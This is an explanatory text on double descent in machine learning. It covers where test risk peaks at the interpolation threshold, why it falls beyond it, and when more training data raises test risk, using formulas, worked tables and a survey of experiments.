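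The tolerance is harder to defend. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and acknowledge that they have no principled way of choosing it. In the running example, where exact formulas give the training risk, the choice makes a large difference:

| Tolerance on training risk | EMC with 40 features | EMC with 160 features |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 40 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 166 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 263 |
| 0.3 | unlimited | unlimited |

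At 0.3 the tolerance is larger than the noise variance plus the omitted signal, so every sample size satisfies it. Below that level, the choice of tolerance changes where the threshold lies but hardly affects how it grows. Quadrupling the number of features multiplies EMC by about four in each of the first three rows. For neural networks, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues repeated their analysis requiring 98 per cent training accuracy instead of 100, and the results barely changed. This suggests that small tolerances make little difference, but a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to only 90 per cent accuracy, which is looser than the 98 per cent they tested.

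The hypothesis gives no number for "sufficiently smaller", and Lafon and Thomas still state it only informally in their review. In the running example, the curve's low point falls from 22 per cent of n with 40 examples to 13 per cent with 160 and 7 per cent with 640, so no fixed fraction of n could mark the point below which extra complexity always helps. This is not a counterexample, because the hypothesis concerns neural networks, but a hypothesis whose critical interval can stretch from 7 per cent of n up to the threshold rules out very little. Nakkiran and colleagues concede that they don't fully understand what determines the interval's width. Their best defense is that the hypothesis also makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict: a change that moves the threshold towards larger models should move the peak the same way.

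That prediction is only worth testing if experimenters can find the threshold without looking at the peak. If they used a loose tolerance and an undefined interval and read the threshold off the test curve, the peak would be there by construction. The definition uses only training error. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured EMC without any test data, training a fresh network on ever larger random samples until it no longer fitted all of them. They retried each failure with three more random seeds and checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, so that they would not mistake a run that stopped too early for a lack of capacity. However, they were studying what determines capacity and didn't compare it with the position of a test peak.

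For linear classifiers, Kini and Thrampoulidis derived separate thresholds for squared and logistic loss on the same data, using only the training problem. The test-error curve for each loss has its kink at the threshold for that loss.

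## Why test risk peaks at the threshold and falls beyond it

At the interpolation threshold, only one set of coefficients lets a linear model fit its training data exactly, and those coefficients are usually very large. Above the threshold, infinitely many sets do, and the smallest norm among them decreases as the model grows. Large coefficients magnify errors on new data, so test risk peaks at the threshold and then falls.

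### The digit experiments and a rerun

Belkin and colleagues demonstrated double descent on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their simplest model used random Fourier features, which are waves with directions and frequencies drawn at random and then fixed. They fitted only the coefficients of the N waves, using least squares on 10,000 images. When several coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, they chose the shortest.

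As the number of features N grew, test risk traced a U, rose to a peak at N = 10,000 and then fell. At the peak, the model could not classify digits at all, while models with many more features did better than the best model to the left of the peak. A kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, did better than the model at any finite N. The coefficient vector was also longest at the threshold and shrank beyond it. The same shape appeared on 10,000-example samples of photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts. In a one-dimensional synthetic version, Belkin and colleagues varied the sample size n from 64 to 2,048 and found similar curves at every size, with the peak at N = n.

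Belkin and colleagues trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images, and test risk peaked near the expected 40,000 parameters. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and training stopped at zero classification error or after 6,000 passes through the data (epochs). Above it, each network started from random weights and trained for the full 6,000 epochs. This change of method prompted the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that the peak is an artifact. When Belkin and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size, the results varied more and training risk no longer fell steadily, but the double descent was still discernible.

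The curve predates the MNIST experiments by some three decades. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) mentions a 1989 paper that may have been the first to show it, in minimum-norm linear regression, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper. Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed it. Statisticians mostly worked with a small fixed set of features or with regularization, users of random features kept N far below n to save computing time, and neural-network researchers stopped training when test risk stopped improving. The peak is also narrow, so an experimenter who tries only a few sizes can miss it.

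In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) again trained the same kind of network on 4,000 MNIST images, with up to several thousand hidden units. As before, test risk fell for the second time between about 50 and 1,000 hidden units, but beyond that it rose again. They suspected that the widest networks needed more training, so they retrained one with 5,000 hidden units. At a learning rate of 0.001, its test loss was 0.523 after 4,000 epochs, 0.515 after 40,000 and 0.497 after 100,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, it was 0.048 after 4,000 epochs. Training loss was zero to three decimal places in all four runs.

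Training for 25 times as many epochs lowered the test loss by only 5 per cent, whereas raising the learning rate tenfold lowered it by 91 per cent and restored the second descent. Slow training can't be the whole explanation, because the 100,000-epoch run had 2.5 times as much training, measured as learning rate times epochs, as the run with the higher learning rate.

Kim and colleagues argue that the poor networks had failed to learn useful features. They froze the first layer of some very wide networks at random values and trained only the output weights. Training error reached zero, but test error was very large. Yet the models of Belkin and colleagues also had frozen random features, and they predicted well. One difference is that Kim and colleagues started the output weights at random values. Gradient descent changes such weights only along directions that the training examples span,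 so with 8,000 hidden units and 4,000 images, the weights keep their random starting values in at least half of the dimensions, however long training lasts. Those values do not affect predictions on the training images, but they do affect predictions on new ones. That could explain the large test errors without any fault in the features, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. Either way, having enough parameters to fit the training data exactly does not guarantee a second descent, which also depends on which exact fit the training procedure reaches.

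### Small singular values

In linear regression, the peak comes from the matrix of training inputs, which has one row per example and one column per feature. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value s. The square of s is the sum of the examples' squared positions along that direction, so a small singular value means the training examples hardly vary along it.

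Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use this decomposition to split the prediction error at a new input x into one term per direction. Leaving aside the noise in the new output, the error of an underparameterized fit is

sum over directions r of (1/s_r) · (x·v_r) · (u_r·e).

Here v_r is the direction and x·v_r is the new input's position along it. The vector e holds the training outputs' deviations from the best possible linear model, and u_r·e measures how closely those deviations line up with the examples' positions along v_r. For overparameterized fits, the sum has an extra term for signal that the training examples carry no information about.

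In the running example, the deviations are noise plus omitted signal, and u_r·e has a standard deviation slightly above 0.5. Fitting a deviation of that size takes a coefficient of about 0.1 along a direction with s = 5, but about 5 along a direction with s = 0.1. A new input typically has a component of about one unit along any direction, so the resulting squared error is about 0.01 when s = 5 and 25 when s = 0.1.

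Singular values this small are typical near p = n and rare elsewhere. For a large matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, the smallest nonzero singular value is close to the difference between √n and √p, except at p = n, where it is of order 1/√n. With 40 examples, it is about 3.2 for 10 features, 0.16 for 40 and 6.3 for 160.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the dip geometrically by adding examples one at a time to a model with a fixed number of features. The first example varies along one direction, and least squares uses only that direction. Each later example adds a new direction, but part of it usually lies along directions that earlier examples already cover, and large variation in a new direction becomes less likely as examples accumulate. When the number of examples reaches the number of features, all the variation along the one remaining direction comes from the last example,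 and it is usually small. Further examples add variation along that direction. Adding features while holding the examples fixed makes the examples easier to tell apart, which has the same effect on the singular values.

### The size of the noise term

For Gaussian features, we can calculate exactly how much the noise adds to test risk above the threshold. We can split one training example's feature vector into a linear combination of the other n − 1 examples' vectors and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The shortest change to the coefficients that raises the prediction for this example by one unit and leaves the predictions for the others unchanged points along the remainder. Its squared length is 1 divided by the squared length of the remainder.

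The other examples' vectors span n − 1 of the p dimensions, which leaves p − n + 1 for the remainder. Its squared length is therefore a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. For a sum of k such squares, the reciprocal has an average of 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite average if k is 1 or 2. Setting k = p − n + 1 gives 1/(p − n − 1) per example. Deviations in different examples are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up, and fitting all n of them increases test risk by

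(t(p) + σ²) · n/(p − n − 1),

where t(p) is the omitted signal and σ² the noise variance, as before. Belkin and colleagues, in their paper on weak features, carry out the same calculation with the inverse of a random matrix. Exchanging the roles of examples and features gives the factor p/(n − p − 1) that applies below the threshold.

With 40 examples, the factor n/(p − n − 1) is 40 at p = 42, 4.4 at p = 50, about 1 at p = 80 and 0.04 at p = 1,000. The average risk is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. Any single training set gives a finite risk at these points, but a few have such short remainders that the average diverges. Away from the threshold, the average is a better guide to the risk from a single training set. Belkin and colleagues prove that for a fixed ratio p/n, the squared error of the coefficients from one training set is close to a predictable value with a probability that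 approaches 1 as n grows.

The exact factor relies on Gaussian features, but the peak can occur without them. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) proves a lower bound, independent of the feature distribution, on the expected excess risk of unpenalized linear regression.

### The exact formula above the threshold

As p grows, the noise term shrinks, but the minimum-norm interpolator also estimates the signal poorly, because n examples carry information about only n of the p dimensions. The interpolator sets the coefficients to zero in the other p − n dimensions. With independent Gaussian features, the n dimensions point in random directions, so on average they contain a share n/p of the squared length of the true coefficient vector, and the interpolator misses the rest.

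Let h(p) be the included signal, the sum of the squared coefficients of the p features in the model. For p of at least n + 2, Belkin and colleagues obtain

test risk = h(p) · (1 − n/p) + (t(p) + σ²) · (1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

As p grows past n, the first term rises and the second falls steeply. Test risk keeps falling only while the second term falls faster than the first rises.

The rising term amounts to shrinkage. Averaged over training sets, each fitted coefficient is n/p times its true value, so with 40 examples and 1,000 features it is only 4 per cent of the true value. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) argues that shrinkage causes double descent, and that overparameterization matters only because it can cause shrinkage. In its examples, adding irrelevant features to a regression produces a second descent above the threshold, and adding irrelevant observations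 produces one below it. This fits the formula well, because shrinkage reduces the damage from noise but also removes signal.

### The running example above the threshold

With both halves of the formula, we can follow the two curves of the running example across the full range of p:

| p | Test risk, n = 40 | Test risk, n = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | infinite | 0.366 |
| 42 | 11.251 | 0.370 |
| 50 | 1.789 | 0.392 |
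| 69 | **1.325** | 0.465 |
| 100 | 1.416 | 0.698 |
| 150 | 1.551 | 4.516 |
| 160 | 1.570 | infinite |
| 162 | 1.574 | 41.100 |
| 200 | 1.630 | 1.624 |
| 266 | 1.692 | **1.292** |
| 500 | 1.784 | 1.487 |
| 1,000 | 1.839 | 1.679 |

The peak moves from p = 40 to p = 160, in proportion to n. Test risk two features past the threshold is almost four times as high with 160 examples as with 40. The two curves are much closer at the same ratio p/n. At p = 1.25n, for example, the risks are 1.789 and 1.624.

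The second low point moves from p = 69, with a test risk of 1.325, to p = 266, with 1.292. A simple approximation shows why it moves almost in proportion to n. Nearly all of the signal is already in the model at this stage, so we can treat h(p) as a constant H = 1.644 and ignore t(p). For large n the risk is then close to

H · (1 − n/p) + σ² · p/(p − n).

Its slope is zero where (p − n)/p = σ/√H, which rearranges to

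p = n/(1 − σ/√H).

With σ = 0.5 this low point is at 1.64n, or 66 features for 40 examples and 262 for 160. More noise moves it to the right but moves the low point of the U to the left. If the noise variance is at least as large as the signal, test risk falls all the way to the right-hand end of the curve.

In this approximation, the test risk at the second low point is 2σ√H, or 1.28, which does not depend on n. More examples therefore barely lower it, as long as the model can keep growing in proportion. As n grows, the low point of the U moves only from p = 9 to p = 21, and its test risk falls from 0.460 to 0.340, toward a limit of 0.25. The gap between the peak and the low point of the U widens from 31 features to 139, and the difference in test risk between the two low points also grows. In this example, test risk in the second descent always stays well above the low point of the U. At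 p = 1,000 with 40 examples, the model is hardly better than one that always predicts zero, which has a test risk of 1.894.

Much of this is due to the order in which the features enter. Belkin and colleagues prove that in random order, which produces no initial dip, the full model has the lowest test risk if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1), where D is the total number of features. The ratio in the running example is 6.6, well above the 1.04 required for 40 examples and the 1.19 required for 160. In random order, then, the lowest test risk would come in the second descent at both sample sizes. The full 1,000-feature model would have the same test risks as before, 1.839 and 1.679, and would be best only because the comparison would no longer include good small models.

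*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* gives formulas for a related case, in which the features are randomly chosen waves and the signal is spread evenly over all D of them. With the signal's total energy set to 1 and the noise energy to σ², the lowest coefficient error above the threshold is 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D, at p = D. Comparing this with the minimum below the threshold shows that the full model is best whenever σ² is below 1, and that otherwise the empty model is at least as good as any other. This holds for any ratio n/D, although the paper describes the choice between small and large models as depending on both the noise and n/D. More examples lower the full model's error only if the noise is weaker than the signal.

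The choice of norm also affects test risk beyond the threshold. In the one-dimensional synthetic experiment described above, strong waves were more likely to enter the model early and the signal was concentrated in them, somewhat as in the running example. Yet the right-hand end of the curve was lower than the bottom of the U. The experiment measured the length of the coefficient vector with weights that penalized coefficients on weak waves more heavily, so the chosen fit relied mostly on the strong waves. In the running example all features are penalized equally, and the fit spreads the signal thinly over hundreds of nearly useless ones.

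### What a peak requires

In the sum that Schaeffer and colleagues derive, each direction contributes a product of three quantities. The error is large only when three conditions hold along the same direction: the training inputs vary only slightly along it, the outputs deviate from the best linear model in a way that lines up with it, and the new input extends along it.

They tested this by removing each ingredient in turn. Their data were one synthetic set and three public ones, on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, which they chose because they were easy to obtain. Ordinary linear regression on each public set produced a sharp peak in test error where the number of examples equalled the number of features. (They varied the examples, since the number of features was fixed.) The peak disappeared when they

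- discarded singular values below a cutoff;
- projected the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training inputs;
- replaced all outputs with the predictions of a linear model fitted to the whole data set, so that a perfect linear fit existed.

The third change removes more than random noise, because any pattern the model cannot represent affects the fit as noise does, even if the pattern is deterministic. Without noise, the running example would still have an infinite peak at p = 40, because the omitted features contribute 0.024 to the variance of the deviations. That noiseless peak would vanish if the model included all 1,000 features, because no pattern would be left out. Schaeffer and colleagues use this point to explain why other researchers saw double descent without label noise in autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and reconstruct them. The compression loses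 information, and the resulting errors have the same effect as noise.

In a similar analysis from engineering, *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed global maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 local sensors. They approximated each map as a weighted sum of 100 fixed patterns and estimated the weights from the sensor readings, so the threshold lay at 100 sensors. They tried all 16 combinations of four choices: careful or random sensor placement, maps with or without the minor patterns beyond the 100, noisy or exact measurements, and least squares with or without regularization.

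The error of unregularized reconstructions often spiked near 100 sensors, and in some settings earlier. Klishin and colleagues attribute the spike to noise or minor patterns (the "pathological signal") entering a matrix with small eigenvalues (the "amplifier"). With neither noise nor minor patterns, 100 or more sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularization removed the spike in every combination. The spike's position also depended on where the sensors were, so when the data are not random, the point where the number of unknowns equals the number of measurements only roughly predicts where the spike will occur.

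### Random features

In the running example, each extra parameter adds a new input variable, and the later variables are almost irrelevant to the output. A wider neural network, however, still receives the same inputs. The same is true of random-feature models, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, studied a network with d inputs, N hidden units with fixed random weights, and output weights fitted to n examples by ridge regression. They derived the test risk in the limit where N, n and d grow in fixed proportion, and then let the ridge penalty go to zero.

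The peak is again at N = n, but it appears even when the outputs have no noise and the true function is linear. The random hidden units are nonlinear, so a finite number of them cannot reproduce a linear function exactly, and the misfit acts like noise. Mei and Montanari describe this as a peak in both the bias and the variance, and contrast it with ordinary linear regression, where only the variance peaks. They define bias by averaging the fits over the noise but not over the training inputs or the random hidden units, so all the test error in a noiseless problem counts as bias. The usual definition averages over whole training sets and would count some of that error as variance.

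Past the peak, the unpenalized risk falls steadily as N grows and, unlike in the running example, doesn't rise again. In their examples, the risk is lowest at N far above n. Each new hidden unit is another function of the same d inputs, so adding units doesn't dilute the signal with irrelevant variables. As N grows, the model approaches a fixed limit, the kernel machine with infinitely many units.

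Belkin and colleagues gave the same reason for the second descent in their Fourier-feature models. A finite set of waves usually cannot produce the smoothest function that fits the training data, but a larger set can come closer. They illustrated this with 10 data points and random piecewise linear features. With 40 features, the exact fit was jagged, and its coefficient vector had a scaled length of about 695. With 4,000 features, the fit looked much smoother, and the scaled length was about 159.

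They also proved a result for noiseless data. If the true function has a finite norm in the space that belongs to the kernel, the largest error of any interpolating function is at most

A · exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) · (norm of the true function + norm of the fit),

with high probability, where A and B are positive constants. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest such bound. This supports the preference for short coefficient vectors, but it says little about the benefit of more data for images. With 784 pixels as inputs, (n/log n)^(1/d) rises only from about 1.009 to 1.014 as n goes from 10,000 to a million.

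*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* extends the general explanation to networks in which all layers learn, and shows double descent in both an 18-layer image network and a linear model. Past the threshold, all the models fit the training data about equally well, but the larger ones can still be more compressible, which the paper regards as a form of simplicity. This explanation is plausible, but it has no equivalent of the exact term n/(p − n − 1). The results of the rerun by Kim and colleagues were also sensitive to learning rate, which suggests that width alone doesn't determine which fit a network reaches.

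Random features also change how the landmarks move with n. In Mei and Montanari's plots of the unpenalized risk at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the peak moves in proportion to n, as in linear regression, but the second low point stays at the right-hand end of the curve for every sample size plotted. For the region left of the peak, Belkin and colleagues cite statistical analyses that recommend a number of random features proportional to √n · log n. This number guarantees a good test risk, but not necessarily the lowest point of the U. If the low point also grows at this rate, it falls further and further behind the peak as n increases, as in the running example.

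## When more training data raises test risk

More training examples lower the curve of test risk against model complexity over most of its length. They also move its peak to the right, because fitting a larger training set exactly takes a more complex model. Nakkiran and colleagues pointed out that these effects can conflict. A medium-sized model may be well past the peak on a small training set but at the peak on a larger one, in which case the extra data raise its test risk.

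### Where the curves cross in the running example

With n = 40, a model with 150 features has almost four times as many parameters as examples. With n = 160, it is just short of the interpolation threshold, and its test risk is 4.516 instead of 1.551. The exact formula of Belkin and colleagues gives the point where the harm starts and the point where it stops:

| p | Test risk, n = 40 | Test risk, n = 160 |
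|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.479 | 1.049 |
| 131 | 1.508 | 1.457 |
| 132 | 1.511 | 1.511 |
| 150 | 1.551 | 4.516 |
| 180 | 1.603 | 2.580 |
| 199 | 1.629 | 1.645 |
| 200 | 1.630 | 1.624 |

With p held fixed, the larger training set gives the worse model for every p from 132 to 199, although at p = 132 the difference is less than 0.001. Choosing the best p for each sample size avoids the problem, because the lowest point of the curve still falls as n grows.

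The right-hand edge of this window has a simple approximation. By the earlier approximation, test risk past the threshold is close to H·u + σ²/u, where H is the total signal and u = 1 − n/p. Two sample sizes n₁ and n₂ therefore give the same risk when

(1 − n₁/p) · (1 − n₂/p) = σ²/H.

For 40 and 160 examples, the solution is p = 198, close to the exact edge. If n₁ and n₂ are almost equal, the condition becomes 1 − n/p = σ/√H, which gives the position of the curve's second low point. A few extra examples therefore raise test risk everywhere between the peak and the second low point.

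The exact formula gives these windows for other noise levels and other increases in sample size:

| Change in n | Noise variance | Harmful values of p | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 160 | 0.01 | 158 to 162 | 5 |
| 40 to 160 | 0.25 | 132 to 199 | 68 |
| 40 to 160 | 1 | 100 to 480 | 381 |
| 80 to 160 | 0.25 | 128 to 214 | 87 |
| 160 to 161 | 0.25 | 162 to 265 | 104 |

The width of the window depends mostly on noise. With little noise, the window shrinks to a narrow range around the threshold. If the noise variance is above about 1.32, the window extends to p = 1,000, and even the full model has lower test risk with 40 examples than with 160. The number of added examples matters less. Perhaps unexpectedly, adding one example raises test risk at more model sizes than adding 120 does, though the increase is slight for most of them.

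The window persists at larger sample sizes. If there are enough features, multiplying both sample sizes by the same factor multiplies both edges of the window by about that factor. At a noise variance of 0.25, quadrupling the data raises test risk when p is between roughly 0.83 and 1.24 times the new sample size. For a tenfold increase, the range is about 0.86 to 1.20.

### One model and a growing sample

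If p stays fixed and n grows, test risk can fall, rise to a peak and fall again, which is *sample-wise double descent*. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked through a very simple case. The model contains all d features, so it omits no signal, and the features are again independent standard Gaussians. For large d, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit is approximately

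- (1 − n/d)·‖β‖² + σ²·n/(d − n) when n is below d;
- σ²·d/(n − d) when n is above d.

Here ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The ‖β‖² term comes from signal that the fit misses, and the σ² terms come from fitting noise. Nakkiran simulated d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, and the average of 50 trials agreed closely with these formulas.

| n | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
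| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,053 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 990 examples, the model is no better than one that always predicts zero. Removing 90 of them at random would cut its excess risk by about four fifths. Someone who already has 900 examples would need to add about 153 before the risk falls back to its level at 900. These figures are approximate and least accurate near the peak, where the exact formula of Belkin and colleagues gives an excess risk of 1.11 at n = 990.

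The low point at 900 is where the benefit of one more example equals its cost. Each example provides information about one more of the 1,000 dimensions, which reduces the missed signal by ‖β‖²/d, or 0.001. To see the cost, suppose the model already fits n examples and a new one arrives. The current fit's prediction for it contains some error from the noise in the old examples, with variance σ²a, and the new output has noise of its own, with variance σ². The fit has to absorb both, and it can only do so along the part of the new example that is perpendicular to all the old ones. If that part has squared length b, the noise term grows by

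σ² · (1 + a)/b.

Nakkiran derives this expression and approximates b by d − n. The average of a is about n/(d − n), so the harm from one more example is about σ²d/(d − n)². That is 0.00004 with 500 examples, 0.001 with 900 and 0.1 with 990. At 990, the harm is about a hundred times the benefit. The two are equal at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), so test risk reaches its low point at a smaller sample size when the data are noisier.

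In this setting, bias never increases with n, because a new example can only add to the dimensions that the data cover. Any increase in test risk therefore comes from variance. Nakkiran notes that bias can also rise if the model cannot represent the true function, as in the random-feature models of Mei and Montanari.

### The smallest singular value

The perpendicular part of a new example is short near the threshold, which also explains the small singular values that cause the peak. Nakkiran illustrates this with d − 1 examples that each point along a different axis. If each has length √d, the typical length of a Gaussian example, then all the singular values are √d, or 31.6 for d = 1,000.

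Adding one Gaussian example lowers the smallest singular value from 31.6 to about 0.7 or less. The new example is about as long as the others, but almost all of its length lies along the 999 axes they already cover, and its coordinate on the last axis is typically about 1. Subtracting suitable multiples of the other examples from it leaves only this coordinate, so the enlarged matrix has a combination of rows that nearly vanishes. (Nakkiran gives the axis examples length d, but the bound of 1/√2 in the note corresponds to √d.) When all 1,000 examples are Gaussian, they are less neatly arranged, and the smallest singular value is only about 0.03.

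### From average risk to a given training set

The exact formula proves that more data can raise the average risk of linear regression on Gaussian features. But the average could rise because of a few very bad training sets, even if most gave lower risk. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (Li, Xie and Wang, 2020) examines this possibility by holding the training inputs fixed, averaging only over the noise in the outputs, and deriving how the resulting risk varies across sets of inputs. As n and p grow in proportion, the distribution of this risk approaches a normal curve whose width shrinks to zero.

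With 100 features, they plotted 95 per cent bands for the risk at every n from 1 to 200. For some pairs of sample sizes below 100, the band for the larger size lies entirely above the band for the smaller one. In simulations at a few combinations of n and p, the bands contained the actual risk 93 to 95 per cent of the time. The theorems require the features to have finite fourth moments, but not to be Gaussian. Above the threshold, the features must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

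For Nakkiran's example, their formulas give a test risk band of about 0.16 to 0.22 at 900 examples and about 0.82 to 1.38 at 990. A normal approximation is rough so close to the threshold, but the bands are far enough apart that almost every training set of 990 examples would still give a worse model than almost every training set of 900.

### The peak before 2019

The first researchers to find the peak varied the number of examples rather than the number of parameters. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter by Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), collects this early work in response to Belkin and his co-authors, who had suggested that double descent had gone largely unnoticed. In 1989, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers on artificial data using minimum-norm linear regression, then called the pseudo-inverse solution, and found double descent in the learning curve.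 They also showed that some regularization helped.

Opper and colleagues followed in 1990 with what Loog and colleagues consider the first theoretical result. They showed that in certain settings, as the number of parameters N goes to infinity, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/N moves away from 1 in either direction. Physicists working on learning often plotted risk against this ratio, so adding data and removing parameters looked the same on their charts. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) traces the discovery back "at least" to Krogh and Hertz's 1992 theoretical analysis of linear regression, which is later than the other two papers.

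Pattern-recognition researchers called the effect *peaking*. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) describes it as probably the first abnormal learning-curve behavior to be identified and studied. In 1998 Raudys and Duin analyzed it for finite samples from two Gaussian classes. In 2000 Duin published complexity curves on real data. Loog and colleagues call them the first of their kind and quite similar to the curves that made double descent famous in 2019.

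In one remedy from this period, Skurichina and Duin improved classifiers that had as many features as training examples by adding purely random features. These features contained no information about the classes, but they moved the model past the threshold where test risk peaks. Krijthe and Loog later tried adding unlabeled examples, which sometimes reduced the peak and sometimes made it worse.

The early work also found cases without a peak. In Duin's experiments, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, improved steadily with more data. Theoretical results also show no peak for the perceptron of optimal stability, a close relative. But the 2022 survey cites work in which the squared hinge loss, a common loss for support vector machines, produced double descent as the number of features grew.

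The peak was well known in linear models by 2000. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went significantly further in 2019, for instance by showing the peak in two-layer neural networks and random forests.

### Translation and image networks

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the same harm in deep networks and found their clearest case in machine translation. They trained transformers, the network type behind today's language models, to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 samples from a collection of TED talks. They varied the size of these six-layer networks by changing the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each piece of a word. Every network trained for 80,000 steps without dropout, a common form of regularization. They measured test loss by perplexity per token, the exponential of the average logarithmic loss.

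The curve for 18,000 samples was lower at most model sizes, but it peaked at a larger size. As a result, models in a middle range of sizes did worse with 4.5 times as much data. Nakkiran and colleagues also varied the number of samples at two fixed model sizes, and for both they found a range where more samples raised the loss. They had not added label noise, but translation probably has something similar, since a German sentence has many acceptable English versions and the training set includes only one.

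Their image experiments showed a weaker effect. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on subsets of CIFAR-10, with 10 or 20 per cent of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. In one comparison, doubling the number of images did not improve test error for networks in a certain range of widths, and in another, even quadrupling it did not help within a certain range. Narrower and wider networks did improve. At 20 per cent label noise, a map of test error against width and sample size shows a ridge along the interpolation threshold, much like the ridge in linear regression. The gain from a lower curve and the loss from a shifted peak roughly cancelled within these ranges, so more data did not help, but it would be too strong to say that it hurt.

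For comparison, they trained a model with 1,000 random Fourier features on images of clothing, and its test error peaked at 1,000 examples, as the linear theory predicts. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports the shifting threshold in autoencoders, which sometimes did worse when trained on larger sets than on smaller ones.

All of these deep networks were trained to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues instead stopped each translation model at the point where its test loss was lowest, 18,000 samples were always better than 4,000. They never saw more data hurt under optimal early stopping, though they knew of no reason why it could not. Well-tuned penalties on large coefficients can also remove the effect. Early stopping does not always remove the peak from the complexity curve, which remained in one image setting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning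 Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* argues that double descent has little practical relevance partly because practitioners usually stop early. That seems to describe common practice fairly, but a team that trains a mid-sized network to zero training error on noisy labels should still check whether its newest data helped.

### The loss and the measure of error

The reversal is most extreme in linear classifiers. Kini and Thrampoulidis calculated the test error of classifiers trained with squared loss on d/5, 2d/5 and 3d/5 examples, where d is the number of available features and all of them are equally informative. With about half of the features in the model, the smallest training set gave the lowest error and the largest gave the highest. This is because the ratios of model features to examples, p/n, are 2.5, 1.25 and 0.83, so the model is far past the threshold with the smallest set but close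 to the peak, on either side, with the other two. At the threshold itself, the classifier is no better than chance, however strong the signal. With all d features in the model, error falls as the training set grows, as expected.

More training data is less likely to raise test risk under logistic loss. Deng and colleagues compared the curves for training sets of d/3, 2d/3 and d examples. The curves did not cross when all features were equally informative, but they crossed near p = 0.4d when each later feature added less information. Kini and Thrampoulidis observed that test error under logistic loss changes less with model size, even around the threshold. A flatter peak makes the curves less likely to cross.

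More training data can also raise one measure of a system's test error while lowering another. Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, built an electronic circuit with 32 self-adjusting resistive elements and trained it to separate two classes of points in the plane. They used between 1 and 64 training points, flipped 7 per cent of the labels, and averaged over as many as hundreds of trials. Test error measured by a hinge loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, peaked at 5 training points and was lower with fewer. The share of misclassified points fell as the training set grew, with no peak.

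Dillavou and colleagues explain the difference by looking at individual runs. With 5 points, the circuit could only just fit the training data, and it did so by drawing very sharp boundaries, which made its wrong answers extreme. With 2 points, it was wrong more often, but its wrong answers were mild. The translation result above is measured in perplexity, which also gives heavy weight to confident mistakes, so it does not show that the translations themselves got worse.

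### Experiments that found no harm

Two studies from 2026 varied both sample size and complexity and found that more data either helped or did no harm. In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to noisy points from the sum of a sine and a cosine wave. With 50 training examples, test error rose steeply from about degree 60 and reached 20.64 at degree 100. With 150 examples, the error at degree 100 was 0.095. The two sample sizes gave similar errors at degrees 4, 22 and 52.

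This experiment was very unlikely to show more data raising test risk. A polynomial of degree 100 has only 101 coefficients, so the curve for 150 examples ends before its threshold. If the range from the running example applies here, extra data would begin to raise test risk at around 125 coefficients. Zhouluo also used 30,000 steps of gradient descent, which probably leaves high-degree polynomials short of an exact fit. That may be why the error for 50 examples rose sharply near degree 60 rather than at 49.

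Zhouluo also trained several image networks on 5,000 to 50,000 CIFAR images, without augmentation or explicit regularization, and found that larger training sets consistently improved generalization. The study did not add label noise. It tested a few fixed architectures, so it could easily have missed a narrow range of network sizes between them at which more data raises test risk.

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, covered a wider range of training set sizes. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits, with between 2 and 10,000 hidden units. For every training set, test error fell steadily with width and had no peak, which they interpret as the second descent. Larger training sets gave lower error.

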